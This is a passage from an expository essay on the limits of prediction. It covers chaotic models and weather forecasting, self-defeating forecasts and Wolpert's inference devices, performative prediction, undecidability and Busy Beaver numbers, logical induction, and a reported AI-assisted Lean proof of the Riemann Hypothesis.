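0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 over one week. Frigg and colleagues applied both to the same 1,024 starting values, all close to the true one. The two sets of results overlapped well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. When the researchers repeated the test with 2,048 different sets of starting values, the Freshman's eight-week forecasts agreed with the Senior's only about a quarter of the time.

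Even the four-week forecasts were unsafe to bet on. The Freshman opened a casino with £1,000,000 and took bets on the number of fish four weeks ahead, at odds set by his own probabilities. The gamblers knew no more than he did and followed simple betting rules, yet the casino went bankrupt within 40 rounds in all 2,048 simulations. Unlike the Senior, whose uncertainty makes her cautious, the Freshman is confident about things that do not happen. Knowing the exact starting state would not help him, because his rule would soon give the wrong state.

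Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, a term coined by Erica Thompson. They suggest that it is typical of nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to causes, and that anyone who predicts with such a model should have to show that the effect does not apply to it. They appeal to results on structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if small enough changes to its equations leave the overall pattern of its behaviour the same. Many systems are not structurally stable.

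Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that structural instability is much weaker than the butterfly effect. A system is structurally unstable if even one law very close to its own produces a different pattern, however small the resulting errors are. They also object to measuring how close two laws are by their largest disagreement after one step. They prove that, by that measure, mixing a small enough proportion of any rule into the Freshman's law gives a law that still counts as close. Some of these neighbouring laws diverge quickly from his, while others give almost the same results forever. The fish pond is one example from this enormous collection, and nothing suggests that its error resembles those scientists usually make.

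This reply succeeds against the general claim, though Nabergall and colleagues agree that model errors are sometimes the main problem. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the European forecasting centre's model correctly predicted that it would reach New York, while the American model predicted that it would head out to sea. A wrong law also does more harm the longer the forecaster must wait to discover the error. Someone who counted the fish every week would notice the Freshman's failures within months, but there is no such check on a forecast of the climate in 2080.

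### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the chaotic system whose predictability scientists have studied most. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional limit on forecasts, about two weeks, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More detailed models have since given limits of about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

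In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better data could never get past such a limit. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so small errors grow faster than large ones. If halving today's error adds four days to the forecast, halving it again might add only two, then one, and so on. However many times forecasters halved the error, they would gain less than eight days in total. In pinball, by contrast, every halving adds the same 0.43 of a bounce.

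If Lorenz was right, the demon is a misleading ideal for weather forecasters in the same way that Norton's infinite cylinder is a misleading ideal for long ellipsoids. As the errors in forecasters' data shrink towards zero, the limit on how far ahead they can predict approaches a fixed number of days, whereas a demon with no error could predict indefinitely far ahead.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on records of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded state of the atmosphere until GraphCast's forecast matched the next two weeks of weather as closely as possible. On average this reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent. In 61 more precise runs fitted to 32 days of weather, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and still had some skill at 33. The adjustments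 were no larger than the usual errors in such records. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather, which would make it predictable for at least a month.

They could find these starting states only because they already knew what the weather had done. The adjusted states cut the four-day error by 62 percent in GraphCast but by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model from Huawei. Much of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

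A later experiment made the original result harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent from adjusting only the data. Researchers therefore cannot tell from an improved forecast whether the data or the model was at fault. Vonich and Hakim now say that overfitting, or tailoring the adjustments to one stretch of weather, may account for part of the 30-day result.

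Some of the improvement was probably real. When Vonich and Hakim accepted only changes to the data that helped both models, Pangu-Weather's benefit rose from 14 to 21 percent, although GraphCast's benefit from the data changes alone fell from 79 to 31 percent.

Machine-learning models may also understate how fast errors grow. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares them with conventional models based on physical equations. A tiny error can grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the conventional models, but tiny errors grow no faster than larger ones in the machine-learning models.

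Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz's simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables had errors that grew about eight times too slowly, but it predicted those variables about seven times as accurately as a network trained on the full data. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time had much more realistic error growth but made skilful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

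A model can therefore forecast large-scale weather well and still be a poor guide to how long the atmosphere stays predictable. Vonich and Hakim's result still counts as evidence, because they compared their forecasts with the real weather rather than with another run of GraphCast. But given this problem and the risk of overfitting, their result casts doubt on the two-week limit without refuting it. Two weeks is also close to the practical limit for now. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models do very well up to 15 days ahead. In year-long runs of nine of them, the failures included forecasts that became unstable, drifted away from realistic values or stopped reproducing the seasons.

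### What remains predictable

Beyond the horizon, forecasters can often still predict averages. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather, from two weeks to two months ahead. It performed about as well as the leading physics-based system and beat it on several measures in the fifth and sixth weeks. Such a forecast might indicate that a month will be warmer than usual, but not which days will be warm.

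Probabilities also remain useful for longer than single predictions. Weather centres run their models many times from slightly different starting states, much as the Senior Apprentice would, and use the spread of results to estimate the chance of rain. Vonich and Hakim cite one estimate that averaging such runs extends forecast skill to about 23 days.

In simple chaotic systems, the long-run statistics are predictable even when individual events are not. The two apprentices' forecasts for the pond were similar again at 16 and 32 weeks because both had spread out towards the same long-run pattern. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some other chaotic systems, the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on the starting state, so a forecaster may be unable to predict even the averages.

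Other systems are stable enough that the prediction horizon hardly matters. Skilled pinball players, as Heninger notes, score mostly where the ball's motion is not chaotic. Even the planets are chaotic in the long run. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to only about 150 metres in 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million. Laplace's favourite example was therefore unusually easy to predict. It was also easy because a comet does not respond to forecasts about it. David Wolpert has proved further limits for predictors that are part of the world they predict.

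## The predictor that is part of the world it predicts

Forecasts of chaotic systems fail because the data are never exact. An embedded predictor, one that is part of the world it predicts, faces a second obstacle that would remain even with exact data, simple laws and unlimited computing power. Its forecasts are events in that world, so they can change what they predict.

### A device that does the opposite

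*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone gives the box a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device. A beginner could program one, and nothing in it is random, yet no predictor can correctly tell the box which light it will flash.

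*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the puzzle to an equation. Let P be the announced prediction and A the box's action, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The prediction succeeds if P = A, but the box is wired so that A = 1 − P. Both can hold only if P = 1 − P, which is false for both 0 and 1.

More knowledge doesn't help the predictor. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. It can then work out that it will print 0 and that the box will flash green, but if it printed green as its prediction, the box would flash red.

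Michael Scriven, who started the modern debate in 1965, did not have the predictor announce its prediction. In his version, the subject has the same information as the predictor, calculates the prediction for itself and then does the opposite. Several critics replied that the outcome depends on which of the two calculates faster. Rummens and Cuypers answer that a real prediction must be ready a definite time before the event, and that a fast enough subject can use that time to respond. This defends Scriven's argument only for such subjects. A person cannot simulate a large computer in the few seconds before making a choice, so for human subjects the announcement matters a great deal.

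### What the device shows about determinism

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in Newtonian physics, a predictor that is part of the world cannot predict every event, partly because it cannot hold a complete description of itself, including its own act of describing. He also used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. According to Popper, a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information.

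Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could refuse all mathematical questions and print an error message, and this response would be easy to foresee. Popper's point about self-description is harder to dismiss, but it concerns a shortage of memory, so it has little bearing on a predictor with unlimited resources. The box with two lights supports Popper's conclusion better than his own arguments do.

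The embedded predictor's failure does not imply that scientific determinism contradicts itself, although Takács, in a preprint on free will, concludes that it does. Rummens and Cuypers imagine an observer outside the universe who knows its initial state and laws. This observer can calculate what the embedded predictor will print and what the box will do in response. The observer's own forecast affects neither the predictor nor the box, so it can always match the box's action.

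For the embedded predictor, the only quantities are the prediction P and the box's action A, and the initial state and the laws fix both. The prediction succeeds only if P and A are equal. Sometimes they are. For example, if the box always did what was predicted, any announced prediction would come true. But determinism guarantees only that P and A each have a definite value, not that the values are equal.

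Ismael explains that determinism seemed to allow more prediction than an embedded predictor can achieve because Laplace's intelligence knows the position of everything there is. In Newton's physics, however long a list of past events is, a body not on the list could still arrive in time to change the result. The difficulty is plainer in relativity. What happens here a year from now may depend on a flash of light that is now almost a light-year away, and no signal about the flash can reach us before the flash does. An embedded predictor therefore never has the complete state that would determine the future.

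Ismael is right about the universe as a whole, but distant influences explain less about the box. A sealed laboratory would keep out nearly all of them, and the box would still make false any prediction given to it. The predictor fails there because its data determine the result only through the prediction it announces. Ismael accepts this too, and treats it as the other half of the solution.

### Wolpert's inference devices

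David Wolpert proved that every embedded predictor fails on some question, even if nobody builds a device to thwart it. He set out the theory in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and simplified it in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Anything we might want to know, such as the weather at noon, has a definite value in each history u, so we can write it as a function Γ(u). The predictor is part of the universe, so the history also settles everything about the predictor. Wolpert needs only two facts about it:

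- X(u), its setup, which includes the question it considers and any data or program it has.
- Y(u), its conclusion, which is either yes or no.

He calls the pair (X, Y) an inference device. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is the value γ?" This means that in every history u where the device has setup x, it answers yes if Γ(u) = γ and no otherwise.

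Wolpert illustrates this with a universe that has only three possible histories. Here his abstract values stand for the weather.

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Sky at noon Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
| c | 1 | no | clear |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c, and in both the device correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?" Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device correctly answers no to "Will it be clear?" The device therefore infers the sky at noon. The definition is generous because correct answers count however the device reached them, even by accident.

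Even so, no device can infer everything. Wolpert calls this result the first demon theorem, after Laplace's demon. Suppose Γ is the device's own conclusion Y. To infer Γ, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will your conclusion be no?" With that setup, it would have to conclude yes exactly when it concludes no, which is impossible. In the table, the device would answer this question incorrectly in all three histories.

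The theorem also applies to ordinary questions about the future. Suppose the device answers at eleven o'clock. Let V be the set of all states of the world at eleven in which its answer is yes, and let V′ be the set of states that these become by noon under the laws of physics. We ask the device whether the world will be outside V′ at noon. In classical physics, two different states never merge into one, so the world will be outside V′ if and only if the device does not answer yes. Either answer is therefore false, even though the question mentions only the state of the world at noon.

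Wolpert notes that the device would fail even if its program already contained the correct answer. In any history where the correct answer is yes, the device answers no. Adding a second device for the questions the first cannot answer correctly, and an overseer to choose between them, would not help. The combined system gives one final answer, so it counts as a single device and the theorem applies to it.

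Wolpert's second demon theorem shows that, of two independent devices, at most one can infer the other's conclusion. Devices are independent if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, Bob and Alice, could each infer the other's conclusion. Then Bob would have a setup that guarantees his conclusion matches Alice's, and Alice would have one that guarantees hers is the opposite of Bob's. Because the devices are independent, both setups occur together in some history, where their conclusions would have to be both the same and different. It follows that in any group of mutually independent devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

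Both theorems hold even in a universe with finitely many states and no chaos or quantum mechanics. They also hold for machines stronger than any Turing machine, including one that could solve the halting problem. So the description of the predictor contradicts itself, as does the description of an agent that truthfully answers every question, and more computing power cannot remove the contradiction.

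The contradiction is narrow, however. Wolpert also proves that for any single function Γ, some possible device infers it. Every device fails to infer something, but there need be no fact that all devices fail to infer. Wolpert says the limits often don't matter in practice, since people want answers to particular questions rather than to every question. A device could flawlessly predict earthquakes, elections and share prices without violating his first theorem, as long as it didn't reveal its predictions.

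### Forecasts that remain true when published

The simplest way to predict a counterpredictive device is to keep the prediction secret from it. The box with two lights does the opposite of whatever it is told, so if the prediction is sealed in an envelope and someone else tells the box what it will do, its response is trivial to predict. Omega, the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, also benefits from secrecy. Its prediction determines what is inside a box that stays closed until the person has chosen. Nothing proved so far rules out Omega's perfect record. If the boxes were transparent, a contrary person could look inside and then make whichever choice Omega had not predicted.

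Many forecasts are useful only if people hear them, but people often respond in ways that change the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, proved that a public forecast can still be correct if the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani proved the same for markets that year in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

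Suppose a poll forecasts that a share p of voters will support the leading candidate. The more comfortable her lead looks, the more of her supporters stay at home, and her actual share turns out to be

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.2p

If the pollster announces 0.6, the candidate gets 0.48, and if the pollster announces 0.48, she gets 0.504. But if the pollster announces 0.5, she gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct even though announcing it changed the result.

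The general proof is short when the forecast p is a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome R(p) must also lie between 0 and 1, so R(p) − p cannot be negative when p = 0 or positive when p = 1. If R has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. For several quantities at once, Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to more dimensions.

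No announced probability can be correct for a strict contrarian, because their response has a jump. Suppose someone goes to a party if the announced chance p of their going is below one half, and otherwise stays at home. When p reaches one half, R(p), the actual chance of their going, drops from 1 to 0 without ever equalling p. A gentler contrarian might go with probability 1 − p, perhaps by spinning a wheel. The announcement p = 0.5 is then correct, though it doesn't indicate whether they will go.

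A crowd of contrarians can be easier to forecast than a single contrarian. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, such as drivers avoiding a busy road. Suppose each driver takes the road only if the forecast share of drivers on it is below a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the forecast is p, a share 1 − p of the drivers take the road. Each driver switches abruptly at their own limit, but the share taking the road falls almost continuously as the forecast rises, and a forecast of 0.5 comes true.

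Palacio-Vera contrasts hermits with trackers, who do what they expect others to do. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since they withdraw money when they expect others to. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes a public forecast, it can come true even when the forecaster had no way of knowing privately what would happen.

The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that this would require knowing the whole function R, including how far people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Real votes also come in whole numbers, so R moves in tiny steps rather than continuously,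 but in a large electorate this causes an error of only about one vote.

### Performative prediction

Machine learning has the same problem when a model's predictions influence the data it later learns from. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this effect "performative prediction" and developed a general theory of it.

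In their framework, each model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), once people start using it. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit D(θ) better, so its owner has no reason to retrain it. This is the counterpart of a public forecast that comes true. Companies usually look for such a model by repeatedly releasing one, collecting the new data and fitting the next model to them.

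The pollster in the earlier example was retraining in this sense. Each new forecast was the outcome produced by the previous one, and the sequence 0.6, 0.48, 0.504 approached 0.5 because each error was a fifth the size of the last. If the outcome responds more strongly to the forecast, retraining can move the forecasts away from the one that would come true. Suppose that for forecasts p between 0.2 and 0.8 the outcome is 1.25 − 1.5p. A forecast of 0.5 still comes true, but a pollster who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.35 and then to 0.725, getting further from 0.5 each time.

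Perdomo and his colleagues proved that retraining approaches a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the penalty for errors), and β is a bound on how fast the slope of the loss can change. For a forecast of one number with squared error as the loss, γ equals β, so the condition is that the outcome moves by less than the forecast does.

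A stable model can have larger errors than other models. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8p when a forecaster announces a failure probability of p. Announcing p = 0.5 makes the actual probability 0.5, so the forecast is correct, but its expected squared error is 0.25. Announcing p = 0 or p = 1 makes the actual probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the expected squared error is only 0.1 in either case. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore do best to announce certain survival or certain failure, and would have no reason to prefer survival.

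In 2025 Perdomo returned to the question that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had raised. He proved that a forecaster can always be accurate in a statistical sense, however the forecasts influence events, but that such forecasts are often undesirable. The strict contrarian shows how weak this kind of accuracy can be. If a forecaster announces a 49 percent chance of attendance before half of the parties and a 51 percent chance before the other half, the contrarian goes only to the parties with the 49 percent forecast. The average forecast then matches the average outcome, even though the contrarian did what the forecaster called less likely every time.

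### People, rivals and oneself

These results show that no predictor can be guaranteed to tell people correctly what they will do if they are able and determined to do otherwise. They don't rule out correct predictions told to a third party or to someone who doesn't mind being predictable. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, you are told that you will help your neighbour repair a shed tomorrow, and you probably will if you see no good reason not to. The results also allow accurate public forecasts of what large groups will do, provided the forecaster understands how the group will react to the forecast. How well real forecasters predict human affairs has to be measured.

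The second demon theorem rules out only the case where two rivals both predict each other perfectly. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both could predict perfectly, both would win, so the coins would have to match and differ at once. One player could still predict the other every time, and a much faster player might. The slower player's best defence is to toss the coin, because a rival who cannot foresee a fair toss wins only half the time on average. Ideal learners that must model each other face a related difficulty.

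Predicting oneself is different because the predictor can also be the contrarian. Seth Lloyd has argued that the only sure way to find out what you will decide is to go through the decision, since a reliable shortcut would run into the halting problem. Ismael replies that the halting problem is irrelevant, because even with a perfect shortcut you could look at the result and decide otherwise.

Ismael's reply is compatible with agents often knowing what they will do. Most people have no wish to defy a forecast that they will eat breakfast, and such forecasts are usually right. Ismael also notes that answering a question about oneself can affect the fact in question, which makes some of these questions impossible and others easy. An oracle asked which answer is about to appear on its own screen will be right whatever it displays. Ismael compares a decision to such an answer, because you settle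 what you will decide by deciding it. What you will then do is less certain. A decision to raise your hand a second from now is an excellent guide to whether you will, but a decision about when to get up tomorrow is a weaker one.

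## The reasoner that knows every consequence of what it believes

An embedded predictor fails on questions that its own answers affect. People fail on many more questions, often because they have not worked out what follows from what they already believe. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs.

Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic has enough information to tell whether 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is prime, but almost nobody could say. The French scholar Marin Mersenne claimed in 1644 that it was. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it is not, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole found that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. A logically omniscient agent would have known these factors as soon as it knew the rules of multiplication.

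### Why the standard theories assume omniscience

The usual logic of belief, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. An agent believes a statement if the statement is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. If the agent believes A, and B follows from A, then B is also true in all of those worlds, so the agent believes B. Logical truths are true in every possible world, so the agent believes all of them, however hard they are to prove.

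Probability theory has the same consequence. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The rules of arithmetic imply that Mersenne's number is not prime, so anyone certain of the rules must be certain of that too. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, don't help justify such a strong requirement. Suppose you would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Mersenne's number is prime. Anyone who has multiplied Cole's factors knows it isn't prime, and can sell you the ticket and keep the money. To be safe from every bet of this kind, you would already have to be logically omniscient.

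In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule, under which people's credences have to respect an implication only once they know about it. This is much fairer to Mersenne, but, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it leaves open how confident someone should be before they know. About one in 23 odd numbers of that size is prime, so without further information a credence of about 4 percent makes more sense than 50 percent, and a theory of bounded reasoning should explain why.

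Robert Stalnaker argued in 1991 that assuming logical omniscience distorts any situation in which someone reasons, because an agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs has no use for deduction. The assumption may do little harm in a model of shoppers comparing two prices, but it removes the reasoning that a model of mathematicians or computers is supposed to describe.

### What no program can decide

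A computer can test a 21-digit number for primality in a fraction of a second, but no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever halt.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program M, whether M halts when given its own text as input. If such a program H existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of M and runs H on it. D would loop forever if H outputs "halts", and halt if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

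In the same year Alonzo Church proved that no program can decide whether any given statement is logically valid. A statement is valid if its logical form alone makes it true, like "If all ravens are black and Max is a raven, then Max is black." For any program, we can write a statement of the form "If a machine follows this program's rules, then it halts", which is valid if and only if the program halts. A program that decided validity would therefore solve the halting problem. Since B follows from A exactly when "if A, then B" is valid, no program can always tell whether one statement follows from another.

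A program can still do half of the task. It can go through all possible proofs in order of length, and if B follows from A, it will eventually find a proof. If B does not follow, the search may never end. Suppose the program displays "no" while it searches and switches to "yes" if it finds a proof. It changes its answer at most once, and the answer it settles on is always right. This makes logical consequence limit computable, meaning that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, though it may not be possible to tell when they have. Someone who sees "no" on the screen cannot tell in general whether it will change.

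In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if a property depends only on a program's outputs for its inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide in every case whether a program has it. For example, we could build a program that runs M silently and then prints a 7. It prints a 7 if and only if M halts, so a perfect detector of programs that print 7s would solve the halting problem. The perfect safety checker is impossible too, because no program can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones.

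### Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962, Tibor Radó devised a game that shows where these limits begin to matter. Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025) describes it as a search for the machine with n rules that runs longest before it halts. More exactly, the Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take from a blank tape before halting. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

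Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell whether any given n-state machine halts when started on a blank tape. They would run it for BB(n) steps, and if it hasn't halted by then, it never will. So no program can compute BB(n) for every n.

Mathematicians can still prove some individual values of the Busy Beaver function. In 2024 an online collaboration of mostly amateur mathematicians proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, the first new value in more than 40 years. The proof, described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), lists 181,385,789 five-state machines and determines whether each one halts. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result.

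The sixth value was still unknown in late October 2026. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026), finding it requires solving a hard problem about a machine called Antihydra, which the collaboration discovered in June 2024. In effect, Antihydra starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and if they do, Antihydra will almost certainly never halt, but nobody has proved that it won't.

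Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, but ZF cannot prove some later values of BB. One can build a machine that searches through every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's theorem, ZF cannot then prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. If the machine has n states, ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) either, because that value and a finite simulation would be enough to prove that the machine never halts.

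*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) described the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. It had 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states from August 2025 until 11 October 2026, and four new machines then lowered the record to 215 by 21 October. The people behind the last three used ChatGPT or Claude to find the machine, to formalize the result, or both. ZF settles BB(5), so the first value it cannot settle lies between BB(6) and BB(215), inclusive. Aaronson has conjectured that it comes no later than BB(20).

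A fact can be knowable even if ZF cannot prove it. Anyone who is confident that ZF is consistent should be equally confident that the 215-state machine never halts. The result shows that ZF's axioms cannot supply every answer, and the same argument applies to any stronger set of axioms that a program can list, as long as they prove no falsehoods about arithmetic.

### Logical induction

If no program can know every consequence, a bounded reasoner needs sensible credences about statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a way to define them, called logical induction, that treats credences as market prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.6 is an offer to buy or sell shares at 60 cents. The prices change each day as a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

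A trader in this market follows a strategy each day for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. A program must be able to compute the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. We value the trader's trades under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems proved so far allow. The trader exploits the market if its losses in these valuations never exceed some fixed amount, while its gains have no upper limit. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits the market.

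Suppose the prices of "this number is prime" and "this number is not prime" are both 60 cents. As with the two tickets on rain, the prices add up to more than the $1 payout, so a trader who sells one share in each is sure to gain 20 cents. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with new numbers, the trader's gains would grow without limit. A logical inductor, a reasoner whose prices meet the criterion, must therefore eventually stop making mistakes this large.

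The criterion is weaker than the old Dutch book requirement. The reasoner has to withstand only betting strategies that an efficient program can find, and it may lose a limited amount while it learns. Someone who knows Cole's factors can still win a bet against it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. For a single trader, their algorithm searches on day n for prices at which the trader gains at most 2^-n dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. The trader's total gain then stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must, by definition, vary continuously with prices. If the trader would buy at one price and sell at another, it does neither at some price in between. Simon's proof that a public forecast can come true uses continuity in the same way.

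The algorithm combines all the traders into a single fund. It gives traders later in the list less and less weight and scales back any trader that would overspend its budget. If any trader could exploit the prices, the fund could too, so the algorithm sets prices that the fund cannot exploit.

The criterion guarantees that the price of every statement settles in the limit and that the final prices obey the laws of probability, with a price of one dollar for every provable statement and zero for every refutable one. Along the way, if an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them prices close to a dollar as they appear, even when their proofs would take far longer to find. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the reasoner's credence that a given one is a 7 approaches 10 percent.

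No program can calculate how long the reasoner will take to learn each theorem. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. We could then take any statement and run two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a later day than its deadline on which the price is still outside that margin. If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price eventually stays below a dollar by at least some fixed amount, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. Together, the searches would decide whether any statement is provable, which is impossible for a program to do.

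This is worse than the slow planner's problem, because we could calculate that the planner needed 2^100 hours to come within 1 percent of the best plan, and here we can't calculate the wait. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It finds prices by trying one set of credences after another, and it can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. It also never becomes certain of a statement that its theorem prover cannot prove. If Antihydra runs forever but the axioms are too weak to show it, the reasoner's credence that it runs forever will stay below 100 percent, however many steps the reasoner checks.

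Logical induction shows that uncertainty about mathematics can follow coherent rules, and that a computable reasoner can approach the ideal. But it helps little in predicting what a real reasoner will prove in a year.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Garrabrant and colleagues open with the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of a conjecture that was well supported but unproved. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

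ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of these other zeros, all with real part 1/2. This doesn't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many more zeros to check.

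The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula gives their number with an error of less than 2 × 10^10.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. His timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. The proof adapts a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem in a simpler setting. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right analogy, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics. AI had already made progress on weaker versions. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint of 30 September whose title claims that no zeros have a real part above 7/8.

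Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than an ordinary written proof. Lean is a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, can check every step of an argument. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

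On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof. Mint (2026) reports that several checkers examined the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them.

Others soon made the proof much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland found no errors in independent checks. It also reports that the often-quoted figure of 250,000 pages for a written version came from a joke by Alpöge. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument on 2 December.

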